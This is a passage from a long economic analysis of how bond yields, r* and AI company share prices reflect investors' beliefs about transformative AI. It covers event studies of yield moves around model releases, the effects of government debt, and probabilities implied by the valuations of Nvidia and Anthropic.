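Government debt is the most common explanation for the rise. When a government sells more bonds, it has to offer a higher yield to find buyers. Between 2020 and 2025, the official projection of US federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20 percent of GDP. The ordinary ten-year yield rose by 65 basis points in the fiscal windows, or roughly 3 basis points for each extra percent of GDP in projected debt, which agrees with earlier research. The four estimates of r* rose by only 0.3 to 1.5 basis points for each percent. Debt may therefore have raised the term premium more than the natural rate, as Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded from the Georgia runoff.

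The deficit has kept growing. It reached $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, and net interest payments passed $1 trillion, according to Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*.

Over the summer and autumn of 2026, many investors began to attribute the rise in yields to borrowing by AI companies. National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026) reported that this borrowing was testing the market's ability to absorb so much debt, and Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* made the same case in October. Seamus Mac Gorain, who works for JPMorgan Asset Management, expected ten-year yields to stay between 4.5 and 5.25 percent until this borrowing recedes, which he did not expect before the end of 2027, according to HeadTopics' *JPMorgan Analyst Predicts Bond Yields Stuck High Until AI Debt Surge Ends*. He also blamed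 government borrowing and central banks that are reducing their bond holdings.

The large technology companies had issued $182 billion of bonds in 2026 by November, up from $17 billion in all of 2024, according to a market commentator quoted in Asianet Newsable's *The $182B AI Financing Hangover* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the federal deficit and well under 1 percent of American GDP. If a dollar of company debt affects yields as much as a dollar of government debt, the 2026 bonds would have raised the ten-year yield by 2 or 3 basis points, and ten years of borrowing at that pace might raise it by 20. The $182 billion leaves out private loans and leases, and investors may expect borrowing to grow much further, so the true effect could be several times larger. But this borrowing can't explain why yields rose between 2021 and 2023, when these companies borrowed little.

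Building data centres can raise rates without any bond sales, because it uses workers, power and equipment that other companies want. Angelo (2026), in *'Inflationary surge'*, reported in Fortune that Federal Reserve economists had warned that AI could push up prices now even if the technology never delivers the expected benefits. If AI does push up prices, a central bank that wants to control inflation has to keep real rates higher.

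Christensen and Rudebusch suggest looking for global causes, since r* seems to have risen in many countries. Three possible causes have nothing to do with AGI. The first is a retreat from global finance, in which Asian exporters and oil producers buy fewer Western bonds. The second is the inflation after the pandemic, which reduced the real value of government bonds and may have made investors see them as less safe, although Del Negro and colleagues (2026) find little sign of this. The third is the cost of moving to cleaner energy.

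### The sell-off of November 2026

Events in late 2026 provided a rough test of these explanations. The Iran war, which began in late February, had raised oil prices, and the ordinary ten-year yield had since risen by more than a percentage point, passing 5 percent. In the week to 20 November, investors began to doubt that AI spending could continue at the same pace, and technology shares fell sharply. The ten-year yield dropped by 20 basis points to 4.95 percent, and the thirty-year yield by 14 to 5.33 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread*.

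Falling yields are what one would expect if AI borrowing had been holding them up, or if investors had become less hopeful about growth. But investors usually buy government bonds when shares crash, whatever the cause. Analysts at the time described the move as a search for safety, and Bloomberg's *Treasuries eye longest rally in five months on haven demand* quoted a strategist who saw little reason for the ten-year yield to fall far below 5 percent.

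Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, thought the sell-off showed that government debt was pushing up long-term yields. He looked at the yield investors demanded for a ten-year loan starting in ten years' time. If AI had been the cause, he argued, this rate should have fallen along with the others, and it didn't. He also noted that companies were borrowing far less than in the internet boom, while government borrowing was historically high. His test is better evidence against AI as the main cause than for debt as the cause, because a distant rate could also stay high for other reasons. The evidence is weak either way, because it comes from a single turbulent week when an election had also just changed the balance of power in Washington.

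AI and government debt are also hard to separate as explanations, because faster growth would raise tax revenue. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, and would lower ordinary yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in. With half a point of extra growth, debt would be near 124 percent of GDP in 2055 instead of 172 percent. Some of the apparent worry about debt could therefore be doubt about AI. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, also considers precautionary saving and concludes that AI may lower neutral rates for some years even if it raises growth in the long run.

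### What Federal Reserve officials expect from AI

The officials who set American interest rates also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower r*. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, argued in February 2026 that AI will probably raise it, because companies will want more capital to use the technology and households that expect higher wages will save less. He had already raised his own long-term estimate of r* modestly. His point about households is the same as the 2023 argument, but it assumes a moderate rise in productivity instead of explosive growth.

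Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, draw the opposite conclusion. They think AI will make goods and services so much cheaper to produce that inflation will fall however much people spend, and Warsh has called AI "structurally disinflationary". The Federal Reserve could then keep real rates lower for some time without overheating the economy. Christensen and Rudebusch interpret this as a lower r*.

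The second argument does not by itself imply a lower real rate. If AI lowered inflation by one point and changed nothing else, the Federal Reserve could cut its rate by one point and the real rate would not change. The real rate falls only if the economy's capacity grows faster than people's wish to spend and invest. Barr expects the reverse, because people start spending their future income and companies start building before the gains arrive. Barr could be right while data centres are being built, and Warsh could be right afterwards.

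If Barr is right, good news about AI should raise long-term real yields, and household saving should fall. If Warsh and Miran are right, good news should lower real yields, and forecasters should expect less inflation. The fall in yields around model releases favours Warsh and Miran, but Christensen and Rudebusch find no support for either side in saving rates or surveys of expected inflation. In November 2026, investors were confident enough that inflation would persist to price in a Federal Reserve rate rise in December. A war had pushed up oil prices, so this doesn't refute the view that AI will lower inflation, but it does mean that bond investors were not yet counting on it.

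## Bond yields around the release of AI models

Real yields have risen since 2020, but they fell around the AI model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. That fall is evidence about investors' beliefs about AI only if the releases caused it, and other news also moves yields every day.

### Thirty dates and the days around them

Andrews and Farboodi chose four labs, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, because these were most often near the top of Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They listed the major updates to each lab's flagship model, from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The list has 31 releases on 30 dates, because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

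They tracked the yields on zero-coupon Treasuries and TIPS over two windows, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, and from 30 days before to 30 days after. Long windows include a lot of unrelated news, but they also capture information that reaches investors early and reactions that take weeks.

The windows overlap heavily, since thirty windows of 61 days add up to 1,830 days but the period has only about 800 trading days. A typical day therefore falls into more than two windows, and a simple average would count the same day's change in yields several times. To avoid this, the paper uses a regression that divides each day's change among the releases near it. The change on 6 August 2025, for example, is partly the effect of Claude Opus 4.1, released the day before, and partly the effect of GPT-5, released the day after. Adding up the effects for every day in the window gives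 the total change. The method assumes that all releases move yields in the same way and that overlapping effects add together.

Treasury yields at some maturities fell by more than 10 basis points on average around the release of AI models. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after it. A 10-basis-point fall in yield raises the price of a twenty-year zero-coupon bond by about 2 percent.

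### Whether the fall could be chance

The first test repeats the whole analysis 5,000 times, each time replacing the real release dates with random ones and keeping the same number of dates in each year. This gives a p-value, which measures how often chance alone would produce a change at least as extreme as the real one. A p-value of 0.05 means one time in twenty.

Random dates are spread more evenly than real releases, which labs may time to answer one another (Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out on consecutive days). When releases cluster, a chance movement in yields during a single week has more influence on the result. The second test therefore keeps the real dates and shifts the yield data relative to them by up to 199 trading days in either direction. If AI releases matter, the true alignment should stand out from the shifted ones. The test needs 199 trading days of data after the last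 release, so it excludes releases after 7 July 2025. That leaves 22 dates, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

They also sorted the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed around them. The forecasts were of when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. A release counted as "faster" if the median forecast moved earlier between 15 trading days before it and 15 days after, and "slower" if the forecast moved later. There were 17 faster releases and 13 slower ones.

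The table gives p-values corrected for the number of bond series examined, because one of the dozen might look striking by chance.

| Releases | Random dates, 15-day window | Random dates, 30-day window | Shifted yields, 15-day window | Shifted yields, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

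Testing two windows and reporting only the better one overstates the result. A simple correction, described in the paper, is to double the smaller p-value. With random dates, this gives 0.078 for all releases and 0.014 for those that beat expectations. With shifted yields, it gives 0.16 and 0.06. The evidence that yields fall around AI releases is therefore suggestive for releases in general and fairly good for those that beat expectations.

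A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for another does not prove that the groups differ, because a test on only 13 dates could miss a real fall. The paper's third test compares the releases directly. It ranks them by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then measures how well the two rankings agree, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For ten-year bonds over the shorter window, the agreement is 0.50 for Treasuries and 0.61 for TIPS, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. Yields tended to fall more around releases that shortened forecasters' timelines more. Over the longer window the agreement drops to about 0.2, which chance could easily produce.

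### Other news, leaks and the choice of dates

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4's release, and investors moved into Treasuries for reasons unrelated to AI. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis leaving out one date at a time, then every possible pair and trio. Yields still fell around faster releases every time, but the fall was not statistically significant without certain pairs or trios. The result also held at longer maturities when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

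The release date of a model is partly a matter of judgement. Labs announce a model, let some people try it and then open it to everyone, and an economist has to pick one of those days. *Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of the study, dates Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024 and Gemini 2.0 to 11 December 2024. The July 2026 version dates them to 15 May 2024 and 30 January 2025, about seven weeks later in both cases.

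Some people know about a model before its release. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had GPT-4.5 seven days early, and the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before it came out. The paper points out that news which leaked before the window opened would make the measured effect too small. That is right, but it does not explain a fall in yields that starts two or three weeks before the release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) notes that a prediction market on the week of GPT-5's release started to move only four days ahead, although rumours about the model's quality had circulated for months. Markets can also react late. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares did not crash until 27 January. With windows this long, it is hard to tell an early leak or a slow reaction from something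 unrelated.

A more basic difficulty is that yields moved so consistently in the same direction. Investors who make no systematic mistakes should be pleasantly and unpleasantly surprised about equally often, so big news should make yields move more than usual, sometimes up and sometimes down. In the 2025 version, the moves around releases were ordinary in size, but their average was clearly negative. The authors wrote that they had not anticipated this.

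If the effect is real, investors must have been repeatedly surprised in the same direction. Thirty falls of 10 basis points add up to three percentage points, yet yields ended the period higher than they began, so other forces would have had to raise them by even more. A trader could also have made money by buying long bonds three weeks before each expected release. Under the efficient market hypothesis, such a profit is possible only as compensation for risk. The pattern may therefore be partly luck, or bond investors may not price AI efficiently.

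### From pessimism about AI to an open question

*Pricing Transformative AI*, from July 2025, studied 17 releases from 2023 and 2024, including three by DeepSeek, and found that yields fell by nearly 12 basis points on average. It did not yet separate faster from slower releases, and its abstract concluded that the releases "may have fueled pessimism". The same researchers wrote in The Asset that theory would not predict falling yields if investors were becoming more optimistic about growth. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* similarly presents the fall as a possible sign that investors doubt AI will raise living standards widely.

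Both versions use a model to infer from the fall in yields how investors' beliefs changed. The model uses forward rates, the rates that today's bond prices imply for lending that starts in the future. The 2026 version uses rates for loans that start in ten years and last up to ten years. If a release made investors less sure about long-run growth, rates for the most distant years would fall most, because uncertainty about an average growth rate compounds over time. Andrews and Farboodi find that all these forward rates fell by about the same amount, 0.098 percentage points for the average release.

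Under the Ramsey rule, *r* = ρ + *m* + θ*g*, the 0.098-point fall could reflect lower expected growth (*g*), a lower yearly chance of extinction or complete abundance (*m*), or both. If only *g* changed and θ is 2, expected annual growth fell by 0.049 points. If only *m* changed, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points, about half the 0.21 points given in the 2025 version.

Over 30 releases, the changes add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected growth or 2.93 points in yearly risk. Both are hard to believe. Someone who expected 2 percent growth in 2022 would now expect about half a percent. The yearly risk would have had to start at 2.93 percent or more, which would have accounted for more than the whole thirty-year real yield of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Investors could have raised their estimates again on other days, but the windows around the releases leave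 few other days.

The paper now describes these magnitudes as surprisingly large and the model's assumptions as implausible. The main assumption is that people can insure against every risk, which lets the model use one representative household to stand for everyone. The paper now concludes only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. According to the paper, the data cannot show what investors now expect.

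#### The price-ratio test

Comparing Treasury and TIPS prices is one way to test whether extreme outcomes explain the whole fall in yields. Suppose a twenty-year Treasury yields 4.5 percent and a twenty-year TIPS yields 2 percent. A promise of $100 in twenty years then costs $41.46, and the same promise adjusted for inflation costs $67.30, a ratio of 0.616. If investors lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction within twenty years from 10 to 5 percent, both prices would rise by 5.6 percent and the ratio would stay at 0.616. A lower estimated chance of abundance would also leave the ratio unchanged.

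The price of Treasuries rose relative to the price of TIPS. The change is marginally significant for nine-year bonds and clearer at longer maturities. Andrews and Farboodi therefore reject the idea that investors merely came to think extreme outcomes less likely. But the relative price depends on expected inflation, so it would also rise if investors became less worried about extinction and expected slightly lower inflation at the same time. A change in extinction odds could therefore still be the main reason real yields fell, though the test rules it out as the only reason.

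#### Why flat share prices settle little

The paper also applies its method to the S&P 500 and to Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use. Apart from a few days early in the window, neither moved differently around faster or slower releases than around random dates.

This is weak evidence against any of the explanations. If the return investors want drops from 7 to 6.9 percent, a $100 share whose dividend grows 2 percent a year rises only to $102. But when the VIX is at its usual level of 20, the S&P 500 typically moves about 10 percent up or down over 60 trading days. Even averaged over 30 windows, a 2 percent rise would be hard to see, and Nvidia's price is more volatile than the index.

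### Whether faster growth makes government debt safer

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI should lower Treasury yields. In their view, a Treasury bond is a risky claim on the taxes the government will collect beyond what it spends, and faster growth makes that claim more valuable. Lustig (2026) makes the underlying case in *America's Risky Debt* that investors now pay less for the supposed safety of Treasuries than they used to.

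Their arithmetic starts from a rule of thumb of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes the official US budget projections. If productivity grows by 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected for ten years, the government collects $572 billion less, while mandatory spending, such as Social Security, falls by only $43 billion. Growth changes tax revenue so much because people whose incomes rise move into higher tax brackets. It changes spending little because Medicare spending depends mainly on how many people turn 65, and a person's Social Security benefits follow wages only until they start to claim them. Together, these changes would add $529 billion to the deficit, but the CBO puts the increase at $388 billion, probably because slower growth also lowers the interest the government pays. Faster growth has the opposite effects.

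Kung and colleagues then calculate the debt's value by discounting future government surpluses. The government is projected to run deficits for the next thirty years, which are worth −$12.5 trillion today. The debt's $32.1 trillion market value therefore comes entirely from surpluses after 2055, which they value at $44.6 trillion today. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year raises the value of the first thirty years to −$11.2 trillion and leaves the value of the later surpluses unchanged, so the debt gains $1.3 trillion, or 4 percent.

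The size of the effect on yields is less clear, because the post gives it as 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. A price rise of 4 percent corresponds to a fall in yields of about 100 basis points if the average duration of the debt is four years, as Chow and colleagues assumed, and of 70 if it is nearly six. The post also gives two figures for how much revenue grows when GDP grows by 1 percent, 1.07 and 1.53 percent. The $572 billion is consistent only with the higher figure. With 1.07, the same calculation gives about $400 billion, which would shrink the effect.

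Even so, the theory needs only modest changes in belief. The post reports that ten-year yields fell by 9 basis points around the 17 releases in the 2025 study. On either figure, the average release raised expected growth by about 0.01 points a year, and all 17 together raised it by 0.15 to 0.2 points. KfW (2026), the German state development bank, reports that the CBO expects AI to add 0.1 points a year to growth. These numbers are much easier to believe than a 1.47-point fall in growth. The argument is also compatible with the 2023 theory, because in its calculation safe real rates rise with growth and the debt still gains value. Without that rise, the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

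AI may improve the federal budget less than expected. Congress could cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, lists other ways AI could cost the government money, including longer lives, support for displaced workers and a shift of income from wages to capital, which the government taxes less. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve thought AI could take $2.2 trillion off the deficit by 2036, but that such effects could cancel more than half of the saving. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner argue in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that this uncertainty is a reason to prefer policies that would work in many scenarios.

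The prices of other assets give little support to the theory that AI news makes Treasuries safer. If it did, insurance against a US default should become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi find that the price of five-year insurance hardly moved, even though five-year yields fell. Treasury yields should also fall further than the yields of companies whose credit has not improved, widening the gap between them. Around faster releases, that gap if anything narrowed slightly.

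The pattern across maturities doesn't fit the budget explanation well either. Around faster releases, real yields fell most on the shortest TIPS, but an improvement in the budget over thirty years should have little effect on a two-year bond. The fall in the two-year real yield looks more like investors expecting the Federal Reserve to cut rates. This counts against any explanation that relies only on the distant future, including the paper's own model.

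### Open and closed models

All the models in the main sample are closed, meaning users can reach them only through the company that made them. Labs such as Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral have mostly released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Björkegren repeated the study with 24 closed and 23 open releases.

Relative to their trend, thirty-year Treasury yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower fifteen trading days after a closed release than three weeks before it, and 11 to 15 points higher after an open release. TIPS yields moved in the same directions by about half to two-thirds as much. Pooling all 47 releases gave an effect close to zero. That would remove the puzzle of how yields could fall so often around releases without falling overall.

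The two studies are more consistent than they seem. Andrews and Farboodi also tried a larger sample that included 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, and the fall around faster releases became less significant. If closed models lower yields by about 15 basis points and open ones raise them by 13, a sample of 30 closed and 14 open releases should show an average fall of about 6 basis points, which would be harder to detect.

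Björkegren is more confident that the two kinds of release differ than that open releases raise yields. In several of his checks, the rise was hard to tell from the trend. Overlap between his release windows may also exaggerate the difference. The 47 windows of 31 days add up to roughly twice as many days as the period contains, so few days lie outside every window. He measures yields against their average trend, so if they are below it around closed releases, they must be above it at other times, which will mostly be around open releases.

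If the contrast between open and closed releases is real, it counts against the idea that AI lowers yields by making government debt safer. An open model that raises growth also raises tax revenue, so yields should fall after open releases too. Explanations based on who receives the gains fit the contrast better. In the models of Maresca (2026) and Caballero, AI lowers safe rates by enriching shareholders or people who save a lot. Closed models plausibly concentrate profits among these groups, while open models spread profits and let more companies invest. Björkegren suggests that companies may borrow to build on open models, which would push rates up.

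He did not find that a model's performance, its distance from the best model of the time or its country of origin explained the pattern. Splitting the releases by Metaculus forecasts did not explain it either, which seems to contradict the other study, but that test pooled open and closed releases. When he separated them, closed releases that shortened forecasters' timelines lowered yields more than those that did not, as Andrews and Farboodi would expect, though the estimates are very imprecise.

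### Why disappointing releases did not raise yields

If good AI news lowers yields for any of these reasons, disappointing news should raise them, but yields hardly changed around slower releases. The table compares each explanation's predictions with what happened.

| Explanation for the fall | Faster releases | Slower releases | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors expect less growth or fewer extreme outcomes when AI advances | Fall | Rise | Fall, unless open models change beliefs differently |
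| Gains go to shareholders or heavy savers | Fall | Rise | Smaller fall, or a rise |
| Growth makes government debt safer | Fall | Rise | Fall |
| What happened to yields | Fell | No clear change | Rose, with less certainty |

Kung and colleagues give one reason for good news to have a larger effect than disappointing news. Because tax revenue grows faster than GDP, an extra point of growth raises the value of the debt by 108 percent, while a point less lowers it by 87 percent. Disappointing news should therefore have about four-fifths of the effect of good news, and for the small changes at issue the two effects should be nearly equal. This difference is much too small to explain why the response to disappointing news was almost zero. Björkegren's distinction between open and closed models can't explain it either, because the 17 faster and 13 slower releases were all of closed models.

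Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the slower releases were not really bad news. Their Metaculus question is about when AI will reach one threshold, and investors may care more about how capable it will eventually become. They also looked at a second question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. Around the slower releases, the forecast probability rose three times, fell once and otherwise stayed the same, for an average rise of 0.5 percentage points. Around the faster releases, it rose seven times and fell once, for an average rise of 1.3 points. If the slower releases were just less good news than the faster ones, all three explanations would predict a small fall in yields instead of a rise, and 13 dates would be too few to detect the fall.

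That answer relies on a few early releases. By the autumn of 2023, forecasters consistently put the probability above 95 percent, so their forecasts could show almost nothing about later releases. Other prices also suggest that the slower releases brought some bad news. Expected inflation fell around them, and the gap between corporate and Treasury yields widened significantly, as it does when lenders worry more about companies going bankrupt. Investors who saw the news as good but slightly weaker would have had little reason to ask companies for a higher premium.

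## What the prices of AI companies and options imply

Nvidia's shares did not move unusually around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, but over longer periods the prices of AI companies have changed far more than any bond yield. One commenter on the 2023 post's companion piece about share prices preferred chip makers' shares to interest rates as a gauge of AI timelines, noting that Nvidia had risen about 161 percent in less than a year. But Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it "futile" to look for AI forecasts in share prices, partly because faster growth can push those prices up or down.

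### Growth and the price of the whole market

Imagine a share in the whole economy, which pays its owners everything people consume each year. If consumption grows at a steady rate *g* and investors want a return *r*, this share is worth a year's consumption divided by *r* − *g*. Substituting the Ramsey rule for *r* gives

price ÷ yearly consumption = 1 ÷ (ρ + *m* + (θ − 1)*g*)

When θ is 1, growth drops out of the formula. If ρ is 1 percent and there is no risk of extinction, the share is worth 100 years' consumption whether the economy grows by 2 percent a year or by 30. Payouts grow faster in a boom, but the discount rate rises by exactly as much. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, get the same result from a model with sudden booms and disasters. In their model, with ρ at 2 percent, the share is worth 49.5 years' consumption with or without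 AI.

With θ at 2, the share is worth 33 years' consumption when growth is 2 percent and about 3 when growth is 30 percent, so news of faster growth would make share prices crash. With θ below 1, the same news would raise them. Chow and colleagues cite the economist John Cochrane, who thinks it is realistic to expect faster growth to lower share prices. Extinction risk lowers them whatever θ is. When θ is 1, an extinction risk of 2.2 percent a year cuts the share's price from 100 years' consumption to 31.

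The real stock market pays out profits, not everything people consume, so shares in general could still gain if AI moved income from wages to profits. Similarly, with θ at 1, a single company's value depends on the fraction of the economy's consumption its owners will receive, not on how fast the economy grows. If investors learn that a company's payouts will soon rise from 0.1 to 1 percent of consumption and stay there, its price goes up almost tenfold, whether or not the economy booms. A high price for an AI company is therefore much stronger evidence about who will gain from AI than about how much AI will change the world.

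### Who would receive the gains

The gains from AGI might also go to people who own no listed shares. In 2023 Chow and colleagues gave the example of investors who expect transformative AI within a year but think only OpenAI will build it. OpenAI was private, so no share index would have reflected their belief. OpenAI had also promised to cap its investors' profits, and a government might nationalise any company that built something so powerful. Competition between AI companies could pass the gains to customers as lower prices.

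A commenter replied that Microsoft's shares should reflect some of this information, because Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in return for revenue rumoured to be capped at $105 billion. Microsoft traded at about ten times its revenue, so the commenter reckoned the deal could add $1 trillion, or 60 percent, to its value. When Microsoft announced the deal, its shares rose by about 1 percent. Another commenter had spotted the mistake, which was to apply a multiple of yearly revenue to $105 billion that would arrive over many years. Spread over ten years, that revenue would justify a rise of about 6 percent, and investors had probably expected much of that before the announcement.

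The gap between listed and private companies has since narrowed. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first frontier AI company whose shares the public can buy.

Share prices also show which ordinary companies investors expect to gain. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) sorted American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After the release of ChatGPT, shares in the more exposed companies earned about 0.4 percent a day more than shares in the less exposed ones. Managers seem to act on similar beliefs. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures how exposed each company's shares were to AI in September 2025 and follows its investment over the next three quarters. After adjusting for spending the year before, companies one standard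 deviation higher on this measure spent about 9.6 percent more on buildings and equipment. Because both results concern differences between companies, they show that investors have noticed AI but not when they expect AGI. An insurer's shares, for example, can rise because software can now handle its claims.

### From a price to a probability

It is still possible to extract a probability from a share price, given enough assumptions. Suppose the share will have one of two values at some future date, depending on whether AGI has arrived. Call its value without AGI 1 and its value with AGI *V*. If *P* is today's price on the same scale and *q* the probability of AGI, then

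*P* = (1 − *q*) + *q* × *V*, so *q* = (*P* − 1) ÷ (*V* − 1)

If a share trades at 1.5 times its value without AGI, and AGI would make it worth 11 times that value, the price implies a 5 percent probability of AGI (0.5 ÷ 10). If AGI would only triple the share's value, the same price implies 25 percent (0.5 ÷ 2). The estimate therefore depends on a guess about how much of the gain from AGI the company would keep.

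As with yields, nobody can observe what a share would be worth without AGI. One reader of Chow and colleagues' post remarked that nobody could tell how much of Nvidia's $400 billion value came from hopes of an AI boom. If the share in the example really trades at 1.2 times its value without AGI, the implied probability falls from 5 to 2 percent.

Fear of extinction distorts the result in a similar way. If investors see a 20 percent chance that everyone will die before the company pays out anything, a share that would have traded at 1.5 trades at 1.2. Comparing AI shares with other shares, as another reader suggested, largely solves this problem, much as Andrews and Farboodi's comparison of Treasuries and TIPS does for bonds. It also removes the effect of changes in the general discount rate.

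The *q* in the formula is a risk-neutral probability, so it has to be corrected for how much investors would value money after AGI. Suppose *q* is 5 percent and θ is 1. If AGI would make investors ten times richer, a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to them, so they must believe the chance of AGI is 34 percent for *q* to be 5 percent. If AGI would instead halve their spending, a dollar would be worth twice as much, and they need only believe the chance is 2.6 percent. Anyone using the formula therefore has to decide whether the people who buy the shares expect AGI to make them richer or poorer.

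The formula also attributes a high price entirely to belief in AGI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) lists several other explanations: investors may expect high profits from ordinary products, accept a low return, value the company's chance to expand later, or hope to sell to a more enthusiastic buyer.

### Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI

In the quarter that ended in October 2026, NVIDIA's revenue was $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its profit was $65.3 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). In late November its market value was $3.6 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

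Nvidia's price is about 14 times a year's profit at the latest rate. If investors want a return of 10 percent and Nvidia paid out all its profits, those profits would need to grow by only 2.7 percent a year to justify the price. Nvidia's profits have just doubled, so investors seem to expect demand for chips to level off or competitors to push prices down. Someone confident of AGI by 2030 would probably expect demand for chips to keep multiplying. Nvidia's price would be hard to explain if most investors were this confident, unless they thought other companies would get the profits.

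Anthropic's price requires much more growth. The company sold its shares at $83 each. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. CNA puts the company's value at the record price at $1.63 trillion. The Business Times' figures imply more shares, and so a value of about $2.2 trillion, probably because they include shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

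Moran's (2026) *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. An analyst quoted in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated news alert, estimated that its annualized revenue was $81 billion by the end of October. It is unclear whether the company is profitable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* calls it unprofitable, while MarketBeat reports earnings of $1.45 per share for the latest quarter.

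A company worth $2.2 trillion that pays no dividends has to be worth $5.7 trillion after ten years to earn its investors 10 percent a year. If it then keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and its shares trade at 20 times that profit, it needs annual revenue of $1.1 trillion. A valuation analysis mentioned in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* similarly arrives at roughly $1 trillion within a decade. Revenue would have to grow by about 30 percent a year for ten years.

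This would be extraordinary growth for one company, but it would not mean that the whole economy had grown at that rate. Revenue of $1.1 trillion is about 3.5 percent of American GDP, and Nvidia's sales are already running at over $460 billion a year. AGI might bring in far more. Wachter and Wachter treat the predictions of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as equivalent to adding 300 million workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion a year in total.

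If everyone were sure that AGI would earn this much by 2036 and that Anthropic would get a tenth of it, the same assumptions about profits and returns would make the company worth $10 trillion today. The table applies the probability formula to the price of $2.2 trillion.

| Anthropic's value today without AGI | If it would get 5% of AGI's revenue (worth $5 trillion today) | 10% ($10 trillion) | 20% ($20 trillion) |
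|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 38% | 18% | 9% |
| $1 trillion | 30% | 13% | 6% |
| $1.5 trillion | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| $2 trillion | 7% | 3% | 1% |

All of these guesses are defensible, so the price is compatible with a risk-neutral probability between 1 and 38 percent. The price also moves too much for a forecast of a distant event. With values of $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the implied probability rose from 4 percent at the low of 25 November to 13 percent eight days later. The shares rose 15.9 percent on one day of that rally. According to MarketBeat, Amodei had just said that the company would start training its next frontier model at least six weeks late, which should lengthen timelines slightly if it affects them at all. Investors also expected funds that track MSCI's share indexes to buy Anthropic's shares soon, which has nothing to do with AGI.

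Anthropic's history is a useful check on how far ahead investors can see. The company was worth around $20 billion in 2024, according to Hindustan Times, and $1.5 trillion when it listed. At the 2024 valuation, investors can't have given that outcome a probability much above 1 percent, although the limit is somewhat higher because Anthropic has since issued new shares. Their estimate wasn't necessarily a mistake, because outcomes with a 1 percent chance sometimes happen. But these investors specialised in technology, and the listing was only two years away.

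OpenAI, which is still private, had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). A target valuation is weaker evidence than a share price, because sceptics can't easily bet against a private company.

These valuations also depend on one another. Anthropic has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing from partners such as Amazon and Google, which is about eleven years of revenue at its October rate. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other suppliers bought some of the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately. If customers decide not to pay much for AI, all of these companies will suffer at once, so high prices for five AI companies are weaker evidence for AGI than five independent prices would be.

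### What the spending on data centres implies

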